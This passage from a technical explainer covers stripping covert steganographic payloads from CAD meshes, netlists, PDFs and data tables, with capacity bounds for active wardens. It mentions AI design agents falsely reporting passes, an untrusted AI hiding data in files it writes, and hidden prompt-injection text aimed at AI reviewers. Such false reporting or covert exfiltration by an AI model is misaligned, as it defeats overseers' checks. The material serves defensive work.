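# Lossy re-encoding and normalization of design and data files against covert payloads

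## Covert payloads in engineering files and the idea of rewriting every file

Engineering files describe things that people build or measure, such as the shape of a bracket, the wiring of a circuit or the readings from a test rig. Most formats for these files allow the same content to be written in many ways, and someone can hide a message by choosing among them deliberately. Information hidden inside a file that has an approved, visible purpose is called a covert payload, and hiding it is called steganography. One defence is to run every file through a program that rewrites it to remove any hidden information, without trying to detect which files hold a payload. The idea applies to documents, data tables, numerical arrays, 3D meshes, CAD (computer-aided design) solids and netlists, which list the components of a circuit and the connections between them.

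In *What Did You Add to My Additive Manufacturing Data?* (2021), Yampolskiy, Graves and colleagues hid an encrypted archive of 36,004 bytes in a 3D model of a statue. The archive held design files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed handgun. The model was in STL, the most widely used file format for 3D printing, which describes a surface as a list of triangles. They opened the original and altered models in two slicers (programs that turn a shape into printer commands) and printed both models on two printers from different makers. They found no sign of manipulation in the software or the prints, and they extracted the archive intact.

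A good print is not evidence that the file is clean, because the features that carried the archive do not affect the printed shape. Searching those features for suspicious content does not help much either, because well-encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. An inspector who knows the method and reads the right features sees apparent noise, which a harmless program might also produce if it set those features arbitrarily. Yampolskiy and colleagues argue that if the cipher is strong and the attacker's software does not contain the key, even a defender who knows the attack cannot recover the data that was sent out.

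Theory supports the same conclusion. In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that hidden messages can escape every feasible statistical test if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography assumes. The proof needs a sender who can imitate innocent traffic well, and real senders may fail to do so. A CAD program probably writes its triangles in some regular pattern, so a random-looking pattern would stand out. Yampolskiy and colleagues concede this and see no way for an attacker to stop a defender from identifying a compromised computer by comparing its output with that of clean ones.

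But that detector was still hypothetical three years later. In *Stop Stealing My Data*, Dolgavin, Yampolskiy and Yung (2024) knew of no study of the patterns that CAD programs leave in STL files, and thought it unclear whether anyone could reliably tell a file with a hidden payload from one without. They concluded that a defender should clean every file, including every place in it that could hold hidden data, because nobody can tell which places are in use.

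### What a rewrite erases

A free choice is a feature of a file that someone can vary without changing what the file is used for. For example, a data table with three rows can be written in six row orders, and if the order doesn't matter to the table's users, whoever writes the file has a free choice among six. A normalizer is a program that rewrites every file passing through it to erase free choices. The word comes from network security, where traffic normalizers rewrite data packets in transit.

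Lossless normalization preserves the described object exactly and changes only how it is written in the file. If the normalizer sorts the three rows, all six versions of the table become identical. This shared version is called the canonical form, the single agreed way to write all files with the same meaning. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, reached much the same idea from data compression. When several messages are equivalent, a compressor needs to keep only one, which removes the sender's choice among them.

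A normalizer can also replace the sender's choice with a random one instead of a canonical one, as the STL cleaner of Dolgavin and colleagues does with the order of the triangles. Both methods destroy the message, but the canonical form is easier to audit. A second, independent program can repeat the rewrite and check that the results match byte for byte, which doesn't work if the order is random. This check matters if the attacker has compromised the normalizer. Yampolskiy and colleagues raise this possibility for a defender who cleans files by opening and re-saving them in a CAD program, since a tampered program could write a payload while supposedly removing one.

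Lossy re-encoding goes further and alters the described object within an agreed limit. Suppose a file gives a hole's diameter as 12.7003812 mm and the drawing permits a deviation (tolerance) of ±0.05 mm. Rounding to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre gives 12.700 mm, which removes four digits that could have carried hidden data and changes the diameter by less than a hundredth of the permitted deviation.

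Fidelity loss is the accuracy, function or editability that a file loses when it is rewritten. It is tiny for this hole, but it can be large for a part whose fit depends on many dimensions at once. Even a lossless rewrite can destroy a watermark. Owners can use the free choices in an STL file to store watermarks that prove whose design it is, and a normalizer erases anything stored there. Dolgavin and colleagues suggest that a normalizer could verify a watermark in an agreed format, set it aside and restore it after the rewrite.

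### Passive and active wardens

The standard thought experiment in this field is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons formulated in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. All their messages go through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects any encrypted text, so they must hide their ciphertext in letters that look innocent.

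According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story was a ruse to get academics to think about a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report information such as the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each side had to work out how the other could use its equipment to smuggle forbidden data past monitors.

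Willie can be a passive warden, who reads the traffic and raises the alarm when he finds something hidden, or an active warden, who alters messages in transit to destroy whatever they may hide, without needing to find it. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) makes the same distinction for computer networks, where passive wardens only monitor the traffic, for instance by statistical analysis.

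Postal censors in the twentieth century were active wardens, free to alter what they inspected. They deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in shipments and struck out innocent-looking sentences in case they carried a hidden message. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The substitution had kept the meaning of the text and destroyed the hidden signal, as a normalizer is meant to do.

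Anderson and Petitcolas give two conditions under which an active warden can close the channel completely. He must know as much as the prisoners do about which variations are interchangeable, and those variations must separate cleanly from the real content. He can then replace all of them with noise. If the hidden signal can't be separated from the content, he can only reduce how much gets through by adding changes of his own. Alice, a prisoner, can alter a picture only up to the point where someone would notice, and the same limit applies to Willie, the warden, who in the story would otherwise violate the prisoners' rights. For an engineering file, the corresponding limit is that the part must still work.

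### Structured and unstructured carriers

In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) called this limit minimal requisite fidelity, the degree of fidelity at which a signal is still acceptable to its users but no longer good enough for the hidden message. A warden who knows that level can routinely degrade everything to it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, describing its work on such wardens, presented them as an alternative to detection and response, which may come only after substantial damage.

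How well this works depends on the carrier, which is whatever the payload is hidden in. Fisk and colleagues call a carrier structured if its meaning is objectively defined, as it is for TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange packets over the internet. A warden cannot add noise to packets without breaking the connection, but he can use the specification to find which variations make no difference to the receiving computer. Images are unstructured carriers. No specification defines which shades of a pixel matter, so the warden adds as much noise as viewers will accept and hopes that it is enough.

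The level of assurance differs accordingly. For structured carriers, Fisk and colleagues have high confidence that a warden can completely eliminate "certain" hidden channels. The laboratory's summary uses "any" instead of "certain", which is a much stronger claim. The paper's wording is safer to rely on, because a specification provides assurance only about the variations that someone has looked for in it.

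Engineering files have both structured and unstructured parts. The order of triangles in a mesh or components in a netlist is structured. It has no effect on the object, so a normalizer can impose any order.

It is harder to judge how much a normalizer can safely change geometry. Dolgavin and colleagues point out that human perception hardly matters for a printed part, because engineers judge its quality by fit, form and function. This ought to help the warden, since a tolerance sets a numerical limit on changes and no such number exists for human perception. But an STL file contains coordinates and no tolerances, so the normalizer has to get the limit from a drawing or an engineer. Even a slight shift of one triangle can open a gap in the surface, and if the slicer fails to repair it, the part cannot be printed. Saboteurs have also used geometric changes to weaken parts.

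For these reasons, Dolgavin and colleagues did not let their cleaner move any point of the mesh, so deviations too fine for the printer to reproduce stay in the file and can still carry data. Circuit files have the same problem. In a design where any resistor near 10,000 ohms would do, a value of 10,013 may be the result of a calculation or a hidden message, and the netlist format does not show which.

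### The tamperer and the author

So far the hider has tampered with a finished file, for example through malicious software on a designer's computer or as an employee who borrows a colleague's model. The design still has to work as other people expect, and there may be an original to compare it with. This mostly confines the payload to free choices and to digits below the tolerance, which normalizers erase.

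An author has far more room to hide a payload, because the author decides what the object is. Anderson and Petitcolas mention that a mapmaker drawing a small map from a more detailed one must make many arbitrary decisions about which bends of the coastline to keep. Two competent maps of the same coast will differ, and no rule identifies one as correct. The designer of a bracket likewise picks wall thicknesses, hole positions and corner radii from a wide range of values that would all work, and there is no earlier version to check them against. A lossless normalizer will preserve all of these choices, because together they are the design. The suspect party in the treaty case was an author in this sense, because its own sensors produced the readings.

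By 2026, AI systems often write engineering files. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) writes that running code from a language model without reading it in detail is widespread in software. The paper also describes agents that took an analog circuit from its specification to a checked chip layout by writing the programs that generated the netlists and layouts. The agents sometimes falsely reported passes, so a separate supervising agent recomputed their results. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent defined by about 1,650 geometric values, which their software turned into CAD solids. From its third design on, the model set some 800 to 1,200 of those values itself.

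Neither work is about hidden data, and a false pass is a sign of unreliability rather than smuggling. But both show that the model now makes the choices. An organisation that does not fully trust its model is therefore guarding against the system that writes the file, and a defence tested only on files altered after they were written may do little for it.

### Import, export and commercial products

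Payloads can also travel in either direction. A downloaded model can bring in malicious software, but data hidden in the order of its triangles does nothing by itself, so a person or an already running program on the inside has to unpack it. Outgoing files can carry secrets to an accomplice outside, beyond the defender's reach. Yampolskiy and colleagues describe an insider whose encrypted messages would be blocked by the company firewall, which makes an ordinary exchange of design files with a supplier an attractive substitute.

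Payload size matters for both outgoing and incoming files. The archive in the statue took up 36,004 bytes, while a 256-bit encryption key takes 32 bytes. A file's residual capacity is the number of hidden bits it can still carry after normalization. A normalizer that leaves a residual capacity of a few hundred bits per file stops the archive but lets the key through. It would also let in a short command to malware already in place.

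Companies market the idea of rewriting every file as content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) describes it as a method that treats every file as untrusted, strips the components an attacker could use and rebuilds a working document from the rest. Because this depends on understanding the format, each file type needs its own treatment. *Content Rebuild*, an entry in the catalogue of defensive techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, describes the core step as rebuilding the file according to its specification, which removes anything the file does not refer to.

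The definitions centre on malware, and a product that meets them may do little about exports. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) gives a simple example, a tool called ImSan for images that are also valid files of another type. ImSan loads the image and writes its contents to a new file without the metadata, which removes anything stored before, after or between the image data. If the format stores pixels exactly, as BMP does, the pixel values stay the same, and any message in their least significant bits survives. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) describes a JPEG tool under the same commercial label that also alters the pixels, which makes it a lossy re-encoder.

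## How to count the bits a conversion removes and the bits it leaves

To compare the two image tools, or any other normalizers, a defender has to count how many bits a file could hide before the rewrite and how many it could still hide afterwards.

Someone who can choose any of k equivalent versions of a file can convey log₂ k bits through that choice. A choice between two versions carries one bit, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten. Separate choices multiply the number of versions, so their bits add. A list of n different items that can be written in any order has n! versions, so the choice of order can carry log₂(n!) bits.

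This total rises faster than the number of items. The order of three rows can hold 2.6 bits, the order of 100 rows can hold 525, and the order of 10,000 rows can hold about 118,000, or nearly 15 kilobytes. The order of 58 records is enough for a 256-bit encryption key, and the order of about 22,200 could hold as much as the 36,004-byte archive in the statue. Duplicates reduce the total, because swapping two identical rows changes nothing. If two of three rows are identical, there are only three distinct orders, which can hold 1.6 bits.

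### Counting the possible outputs

A deterministic normalizer always turns the same input into the same output. If it can produce N different files, one file carries at most log₂ N hidden bits, however many versions the sender had to choose from, because the recipient can distinguish only versions that still differ after the rewrite.

This bound comes from research on software that leaks secrets, where the secret input corresponds to the hider's file. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves it in two steps. An output can't reveal more about the input than the output's own entropy, which measures in bits how hard the output is to predict, and the entropy of N possible outputs is at most log₂ N. The leak reaches that maximum when the N outputs are equally likely. *NIFuzz* (2025) gives an example program with four possible outputs, so its capacity is 2 bits, although it leaks only 0.5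 bits on average. Capacity is the figure to use here because the average depends on which inputs occur, and a hider chooses the input.

The bound also holds for a single short message. According to *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011), the maximum is still log₂ N if we measure the leak by an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try, so seeing the output can multiply that chance by at most N. The same work shows that two programs can have equal capacities and still erase different information. Of four versions a, b, c and d, one normalizer might merge a, b and c, while another merges a with b and c with d. Each leaves two outputs, or one bit.

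N counts only the outputs that the file's users would accept. If the normalizer writes each design in exactly one way, N is 1 for a tamperer who has to deliver one particular design, which leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits. For an author, N is the number of designs that would work.

For example, a parts list has three rows, for a bolt, a nut and a washer, which can appear in 6 orders. The bolt's length can be in either of 2 units, millimetres or centimetres. The last digit of that length, 12.0_ mm, doesn't matter, so it can take any of 10 values. There are therefore 6 × 2 × 10 = 120 acceptable files.

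| Conversion | Distinct outputs | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 6.91 |
| Sort the rows | 20 | 4.32 |
| Also write the length in millimetres | 10 | 3.32 |
| Also round it to the nearest 0.1 mm | 2 | 1.00 |

The rounding step leaves two possible outputs because lengths from 12.00 to 12.04 become 12.0 and the rest become 12.1. Rounding to whole millimetres, if the bolt's fit allows it, would turn all ten lengths into 12 and leave no bits. The one bit that rounding to tenths leaves is harmless in a single list, but 256 such lists could carry a 256-bit key.

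### Sorting or shuffling

Sorting the rows of the parts list leaves only one possible order, so it leaves zero bits. A fair shuffle also leaves zero bits, because each of the six orders comes out with probability 1/6 whichever one went in. The output-count bound doesn't apply to the shuffle because the shuffle isn't deterministic. Six files can come out, but the sender can't influence which one does.

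The shuffle works only if its random numbers are unpredictable. A recipient who can predict them can undo the shuffle and read the original order, which restores all log₂ n! bits. A normalizer could avoid this by sorting the rows before it shuffles them, but sorting already removes the original order, so the shuffle would be unnecessary.

Designers of voting machines faced the same choice, because the order of the stored ballots can reveal who voted for whom. Molnar, Kohno and colleagues (2006), in *Tamper-Evident, History-Independent, Subliminal-Free Data Structures on PROM Storage*, compared several ways to store votes on a write-once chip. They assumed that malicious voting software might mark ballots through their position in memory. Random placement used the least space, but it was free of hidden channels only if someone had verified that the random number generator was perfect. A sorted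 list needed no random numbers, but it took more space because the machine had to write a fresh copy of the list after every vote. A normalizer receives the whole file at once and sorts it once, so it avoids using most of that extra space.

Real ballot scanners have failed in this way. *DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined Dominion Voting Systems scanners used in parts of 21 US states. The scanners labelled each ballot with a record number meant to conceal the order of voting. But all scanners of a given model took their numbers from the same fixed cycle of one million, and only the starting point varied, so anyone could use public data to put the ballots back in order.

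Counting the random bits would have exposed the problem. The order of 500 ballots holds about 3,770 bits, and a random starting point among a million adds at most 20 random bits, so nearly all of the information in the order must survive. Dominion released a fix, but not every state installed it promptly. *Security Vulnerability in a Voting System* (Schneier on Security, 2026) includes a researcher's account of exploiting the flaw on data from Georgia's May 2026 primary, nearly four years after the flaw was disclosed. The researcher gave a coding agent the original paper, the lists of early voters and the published ballot records.

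Good cryptographic generators also start from a short seed, often 128 or 256 bits. A 128-bit seed cannot produce every order of 35 items. A shuffle that uses one of these generators is safe because nobody can feasibly guess the seed. This is a weaker guarantee than sorting gives, since sorting leaves exactly zero bits in the order.

Sorting has another advantage when someone sees a file more than once. *History-Independent Dynamic Partitioning*, by Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, cites a theorem about data structures in which every state can be reached from every other. Viewing such a structure repeatedly reveals nothing about its past only if each state has a single canonical representation, once any initial random settings are fixed. If each export shuffled the parts list afresh, two exports of an unchanged list would usually differ, and the difference would show that someone had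 run the export again.

An auditor can repeat a sort from the input alone, but repeating a shuffle also requires its seed. The operator would have to log that seed, and anyone who obtains the log can undo the shuffle.

### The Gaussian watermarking game

Lossy re-encoding needs a different calculation, because there is no list of equivalent versions to count, and both the hider and the normalizer can shift the numbers slightly. Information theorists studied this contest as a problem in copyright protection, where an owner embeds a watermark in data and a pirate tries to remove it without spoiling the data. A normalizer takes the pirate's role.

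Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (2002), solved a version in which the data are n numbers drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. Three quantities define the game:

- σ² is the variance of the original numbers, which they call the covertext.
- D₁ is the embedder's limit, the largest mean squared change that the embedder may make to the covertext.
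- D₂ is the warden's limit, the largest mean squared change that the warden may then make to the marked numbers.

The embedder shares a secret key with the recipient. The warden knows the embedding method but not the key. The capacity C is the highest rate, in bits per number, at which the recipient can read the message with a chance of error that shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the warden does within the limit. It is the same whether or not the recipient has the original data, so withholding the original from an accomplice doesn't lower it. Cohen and Lapidoth's formula, with their abbreviations written out, is

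C = max over A of ½ log₂ [ 1 + (1 − D₂/A) × (D₁ − (A − σ² − D₁)²/(4σ²)) / D₂ ]

Here A is the mean square of the marked numbers. The embedder can choose any A from (σ − √D₁)² to (σ + √D₁)², provided A is at least D₂. The second factor, which contains D₁, is the part of the embedder's change that is unrelated to the covertext and can therefore carry a message.

In most engineering data the numbers vary far more than their tolerances allow, so σ² is much larger than D₁ and D₂, and the formula becomes simple. Set A = σ² + D₁. The squared term vanishes, leaving (1 − D₂/A) × D₁/D₂ inside the logarithm, and D₂/A is close to zero. No other A can do noticeably better, because the first factor never exceeds 1 and the second never exceeds D₁. The capacity is therefore approximately

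C ≈ ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂)

If the warden may change the numbers as much as the embedder did (D₂ = D₁), the capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits per number. If D₂ = 9·D₁, it is ½ log₂(10/9), or about 0.076 bits. Since the limits are mean squares, a ratio of nine means the warden's typical shift is three times the embedder's. In a file of 10,000 numbers, the stronger rewrite cuts the capacity from 5,000 bits to about 760, which is still enough for a 256-bit key.

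Reducing the capacity further requires much larger shifts. When D₂ is many times D₁, the capacity is about 0.72 × D₁/D₂ bits per number, so tripling the size of the warden's shifts divides it by nine. To cut the capacity of a file with a million numbers to 256 bits, the warden's typical shift would have to be about 53 times the embedder's. That may be possible if the embedder works far below the tolerance, but if the embedder uses the whole tolerance, shifts that large would ruin the part.

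### When the capacity reaches zero

The capacity is exactly zero only if D₂ ≥ (σ + √D₁)². The right-hand side is the largest mean square that the marked numbers can have. A warden allowed that much distortion may replace every number with zero, which discards the data along with the message. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 10 mm and the embedder typically shifts them by 0.1 mm, the warden would need permission to change them by typically 10.1 mm. Lossy re-encoding can therefore reduce the capacity in this model but can't eliminate it if the data must remain useful.

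This result assumes that every file stays within the limits (formally, that the limits hold almost surely). If they only have to hold on average, Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity is zero. The warden can blank a small random fraction of files and leave the rest untouched. In the example above, a warden with an average limit of D₂ = 1 mm² could blank about 1 percent of files. No message then gets through reliably, because the chance of losing it doesn't fall as files get longer.

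This zero capacity under an average limit is worthless to a defender. About 99 percent of the files would arrive with their payloads intact, and the hider could send the message again. The rest would be blanked and useless to everyone. A specification for a normalizer should therefore set its limits for each file rather than on average.

### Why adding noise is not the best attack

On Gaussian data, the warden's best attack shrinks every number toward zero, multiplying it by c = 1 − D₂/A, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance c × D₂. The total mean squared change is D₂, the warden's full allowance. A recipient who scales the numbers back up also scales up the noise, to a variance of D₂/c, which is larger than D₂. Cohen and Lapidoth show that a warden who can only add random noise leaves a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂), which is strictly more than the best attack leaves.

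The two steps together have the same effect as the best possible lossy compression of Gaussian data. They improve substantially on noise alone when the warden's limit is comparable to the variance of the data. When σ², D₁ and D₂ are all equal, noise alone leaves 0.5 bits per number and the two steps leave 0.32. For tight tolerances, the choice between noise and compression hardly affects this calculation. For example, with a standard deviation of 10 mm and a warden's limit of 1 mm², c is about 0.99 and the improvement is negligible.

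### Channels without a secret key

The warden is in a much stronger position if the hider and recipient share no secret. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) proves that the number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the file's length. If 100 errors are enough in a file of 10,000 symbols, a file of a million needs on the order of 1,000, so the share of symbols the warden must alter falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Spreading a message over a larger file therefore makes it less robust. The law holds even for one short message of fixed length, and even if the warden must place the errors at random.

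An older square-root law limits how much a hider can embed without detection by a passive warden, and this limit also grows more slowly than the file. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) finds that noise lowers the limit. Without noise, a hider can typically convey about log n bits with each changed symbol, but on a noisy channel error correction uses up that advantage, and only about √n bits get through in n symbols.

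In Li and Craver's main example, two parties who have never met use the channel to agree on a key. A warden can postpone that first exchange indefinitely with a vanishingly small error rate. The law gives no protection against an insider who agreed on a key with an accomplice beforehand. It may help against malicious software that encrypts its payload to an outsider's public key but places the bits by a fixed method, because defenders who have captured the software and taken it apart would know where the payload goes even though they couldn't read it.

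### Compression as a limit on hiding

Compression gives another bound, which needs no assumption about how the warden disturbs the numbers. Karakos and Papamarcou (2001), in *A Relationship Between Quantization and Watermarking Rates*, studied Gaussian data stored with R bits per number, where the stored version carries a message and has to stay within a mean squared distance D of the original. Describing the data that accurately takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits per number. Only what is left can carry the message:

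hidden bits per number ≤ R − ½ log₂(σ²/D)

With the same 10 mm standard deviation and a typical permitted error of 0.1 mm, describing the data takes ½ log₂ 10,000, or about 6.64 bits per number. A format with 16 bits per number therefore leaves room for at most 9.36 hidden bits per number, and one with 7 bits leaves at most 0.36. This limit is the output-count bound minus the bits needed to describe the real data. The subtraction applies to a tamperer because the file must resemble an existing original. An author who invents the numbers has no original to match and can use all R bits, as long as the resulting design is acceptable.

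Karakos and Papamarcou also calculated the hidden rate when Gaussian noise with variance D_A disturbs the compressed file. However many bits the format uses, the rate then cannot exceed ½ log₂(1 + D/D_A), which is 0.5 bits if the noise is as large as the permitted error. Noise of that size cuts the limit for the 16-bit format from 9.36 bits to at most 0.5. It doesn't lower the limit for the 7-bit format, which was already below 0.5, so adding it there only makes the data less accurate. Their model assumes the recipient has the original data, which may help the hider and cannot hinder them.

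Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give a more general bound for a passive warden. The hidden message can be no larger than the compressed size of the exact data minus the compressed size of the data stored within the hider's limit. If ideal compressors reduced a file to 10 megabytes exactly and to 4 megabytes within that limit, it could hide at most 6 megabytes. Real compressors are not ideal, so measured sizes give only a rough estimate, but that may show which files to examine first.

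### Where real files depart from the models

All three models treat the numbers in a file as independent draws from one distribution. Wang and Moulin call this a simplifying approximation, and it fits engineering files poorly because neighbouring points on a smooth surface have similar coordinates and symmetrical parts repeat the same dimensions. A warden who knows these regularities can predict much of the real content and remove deviations from it. Cohen and Lapidoth's formula is an upper limit in this respect, because independent Gaussian numbers are the least predictable of all well-behaved data with a given variance, and therefore the easiest to hide in.

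Their extreme example is data that take only the values +σ and −σ. A warden can round each number to the nearer of the two, so the embedder has to shift a number by at least σ to have any effect. If D₁ is 1 percent of σ², at most 0.08 bits per number survive, compared with roughly 0.5 in the Gaussian case with D₂ = D₁. Drill sizes and resistor values likewise come in standard series, and rounding to the series would remove more bits than the formula implies wherever a design uses standard values.

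Mean squared error is also a crude measure of damage to a design. It allows a large change in one number if the others don't change, while a tolerance usually limits each dimension separately. The error is the same whether two holes shift by 0.1 mm in the same direction, which may be harmless, or in opposite directions, which may stop a part from fitting.

Files also contain free choices alongside numbers, and the Gaussian game leaves those choices out. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) extends the theory to data whose readers care only about meaning, so several written forms count as the same. If the hider gets no extra freedom to change the meaning, merging the equivalent forms can't raise the capacity above its classical value. This supports putting files in canonical form before rounding, provided the operator doesn't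 also relax the limits on the design itself.

The order of play may be the most serious mismatch. In Cohen and Lapidoth's game, the hider commits to a method first and the warden responds. A company that installs a commercial normalizer has committed first, and a hider can buy a copy and test files against it. For a fixed, deterministic normalizer, the output count is the safer figure, and it can be higher than the game's answer. Suppose the hider may shift each number by up to half a rounding step, and the normalizer then rounds it, which also moves it by up to half a step. The two limits are equal, so the Gaussian approximation gives 0.5 bits per number. But each number can come out as either of two neighbouring grid values, so the output count gives 1 bit.

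## Stripping metadata and rewriting documents and data tables in one standard form

A normalizer can work through the free choices in a document or data table layer by layer, from the file's packaging down to how each number is written, and reduce most layers to a single form without loss. But people sometimes use a supposedly free choice to record something that matters, and a normalizer that isn't designed to preserve that information will destroy it.

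### From the packaging to the digits

The outermost layer of a file is its container. A modern Word or Excel file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, and a PDF is a collection of objects such as pages, fonts and images. The parts of an archive can come in any order, each with its own modification time, and a compressor can encode the same contents in many ways. According to the US National Security Agency's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), the objects in most PDFs can also come in any order. The order of 1,000 objects can encode about 8,500 bits, slightly more than a kilobyte.

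The normalizer unpacks the file, sorts its parts, sets every date to the same value and compresses the result, always with the same program and setting. Readers lose only the dates. A digital signature over the original bytes will no longer match, so someone has to check it before the rewrite and sign the new file afterwards.

The normalizer next removes all metadata, such as the author's name, the software used and the place where a photograph was taken. Official guidance, such as the Publications Office of the EU's *Removing metadata and personal information*, last updated in June 2025, recommends doing this before sharing a file. It is harder than it sounds because a file can store metadata in several places. A PDF can hold the same fields in two formats and attach more to a single page, and an image inside it can keep its own camera data after someone has emptied the document's fields.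 If an engineer needs some of the metadata, such as the camera settings for taking measurements from a photograph, the normalizer should first copy those values into ordinary fields that people can see and check.

Besides metadata, a PDF can contain objects that no page displays. Many are useful, such as accessibility features and the machine-read text in scanned documents, which *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025) lists among the common kinds of invisible content in PDFs. Others are left over from incremental updates, which add the new version of an object and may leave the old one in the file. The format also puts few limits on what can sit between objects, so the NSA warned that almost anything could be there. A normalizer copies only the objects that the visible pages use, which removes the leftovers but also any useful invisible content that it doesn't regenerate.

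Hidden text in a manuscript can carry instructions to an AI reviewer. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) sets out a protocol for journal manuscripts that removes white text on a white background, text of font size zero and zero-width characters. The protocol outputs plain text and logs what it removed. It would damage a Persian manuscript, because the zero-width non-joiner, which is on its list of characters to remove, is part of correct Persian spelling.

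Visible characters can also have several encodings. The letter é can be a single code or an e followed by an accent code, so each é can carry one bit. Unicode, the standard for character codes, defines a normal form called NFC that converts both to the single code. NFC also replaces the ohm sign with the Greek capital omega, which looks the same. A stronger form, NFKC, turns 10³ into 103, which would be a serious error in an engineering document. Neither form merges look-alikes from different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letter a, so a normalizer may also have to restrict which alphabets a file can use. The normalizer can reduce each run of spaces to one in ordinary prose, but not in a fixed-width table, where spaces mark the columns.

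The order of named fields rarely matters, and the normalizer sorts them by name. The order of rows matters more often.

The last thing to standardize is how numbers are written, since 12.7, 12.70 and 1.27e1 are all the same value. A file of a million whole numbers, each written with or without a final ".0", can hide a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Removing final zeros is harmless in most tables, but on many engineering drawings the number of decimal places sets the default tolerance, so 12.7 and 12.70 allow different deviations. For these drawings, the normalizer has to record the tolerance separately or write a fixed number of decimals. Rounding the values is a separate step that loses information.

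### Deleting known fields or rebuilding the file

Parse-and-rebuild software reads (parses) a file into a strict model, which lists everything the output may contain, then discards the original and writes a new file from the model alone. A model of a parts list might allow only a part number, a length in millimetres and a quantity. It has no field for comments, extra columns or bytes after the end of the table, so they can't reach the new file. A program that instead deletes only the fields known to be risky lets through anything its developers didn't anticipate.

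The parser also has to be strict. Adobe's Acrobat viewer repairs some malformed files so that people can open them, but a normalizer that does the same may misread a file that doesn't fit its model of the format. Rejecting such files is safer, though it will annoy people whose software writes slightly faulty PDFs. The model differs by format, and the NSA issued separate guidance documents on JSON, Unicode text and the PNG, TIFF and EXIF formats between July 2017 and February 2018.

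Deletion can fail even for well-known metadata fields. When ExifTool, a popular metadata editor, edits a PDF, it adds the change as an update and leaves the old information in the file. Its documentation describes all such edits as reversible and calls this a potential security problem.

The NSA's 2008 procedure regenerates the whole PDF instead. Users clean the source document, tighten Acrobat's security settings, check the file's compatibility, regenerate it with PDF Optimizer and run a final search for hidden text. The procedure merges all layers into one, so a reader of an architectural or engineering drawing can no longer switch components on and off. It also turns forms into static pages, removes scripts and attachments, and reduces colour images above 225 pixels per inch to 150.

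Stripping a PDF's hidden data also removes the tags that screen readers for blind users depend on. The NSA prefers to fix this by having Acrobat generate new tags from the cleaned document. These will probably be worse than the originals, but they contain nothing the sender wrote. The same approach would work for other useful hidden data that a program can derive from the visible content, such as search indexes.

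Some hidden content survives even this. Acrobat leaves images that sit behind other images, because it can't distinguish hidden images from transparent ones that a designer overlapped deliberately. It also leaves text that is close to the background colour if the difference in colour exceeds its tolerance.

A rebuild also depends on a model that covers what users need, which is difficult for rich formats. In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) tested cleaning tools on LaTeX, the typesetting language many scientists use for papers. The converter pandoc rebuilds the source, but it reformatted the text heavily and broke common journal templates, so they could not reasonably apply it at scale.

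Their own tool, ALC-NG, is a compromise that uses a parser to find removable content. On 2.32 million papers, it removed hidden content from 98 percent but failed on or visibly changed 15 percent. Google's cleaner, which matches text patterns instead of parsing, helped with 91 percent, failed on or changed 19 percent, and left thousands of comments behind. A one-line script broke only about 4 percent but missed many kinds of hidden content. ALC-NG cleans metadata with ExifTool, so the old metadata in a paper's PDF figures may still be recoverable unless a later step rewrites the figures.

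### Redaction and layout

People have made the same mistake in redaction, the removal of visible content before publication. In 2005 the multinational force in Iraq published a PDF report on the shooting of an Italian officer near Baghdad airport, with the classified passages blocked out. Readers recovered the text by copying and pasting it.

NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) tells users to delete sensitive content instead of covering it, paste what is left into a blank Word document, ideally section by section, and convert that document to PDF. Pasting into a blank document is a manual form of parse-and-rebuild. Conversion alone is not enough because it can carry metadata across, and one setting attaches the original Word file to the PDF.

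The NSA also suggested replacing deleted text with meaningless text of the same size to preserve the layout, but the layout also carries information. Bland et al. (2023) surveyed 11 popular PDF redaction tools and found that two left the text they were meant to redact in the file. The other nine preserved the exact positions of the remaining characters, which can help someone work out the missing words. Character positions can also carry a covert payload, since a reader won't notice a character that has moved by less than a pixel. A normalizer that rebuilds a page should therefore set the text again with standard spacing.

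### How often cleaning fails

In the best-known measurement, *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021) collected 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries and sorted them into four levels.

| Level | State of the file | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete metadata | 16,199 (41%) |
| 1 | Some metadata fields missing | 13,956 (35%) |
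| 2 | No metadata, but weak cleaning | 6,196 (16%) |
| 3 | No sensitive information found | 3,313 (8%) |

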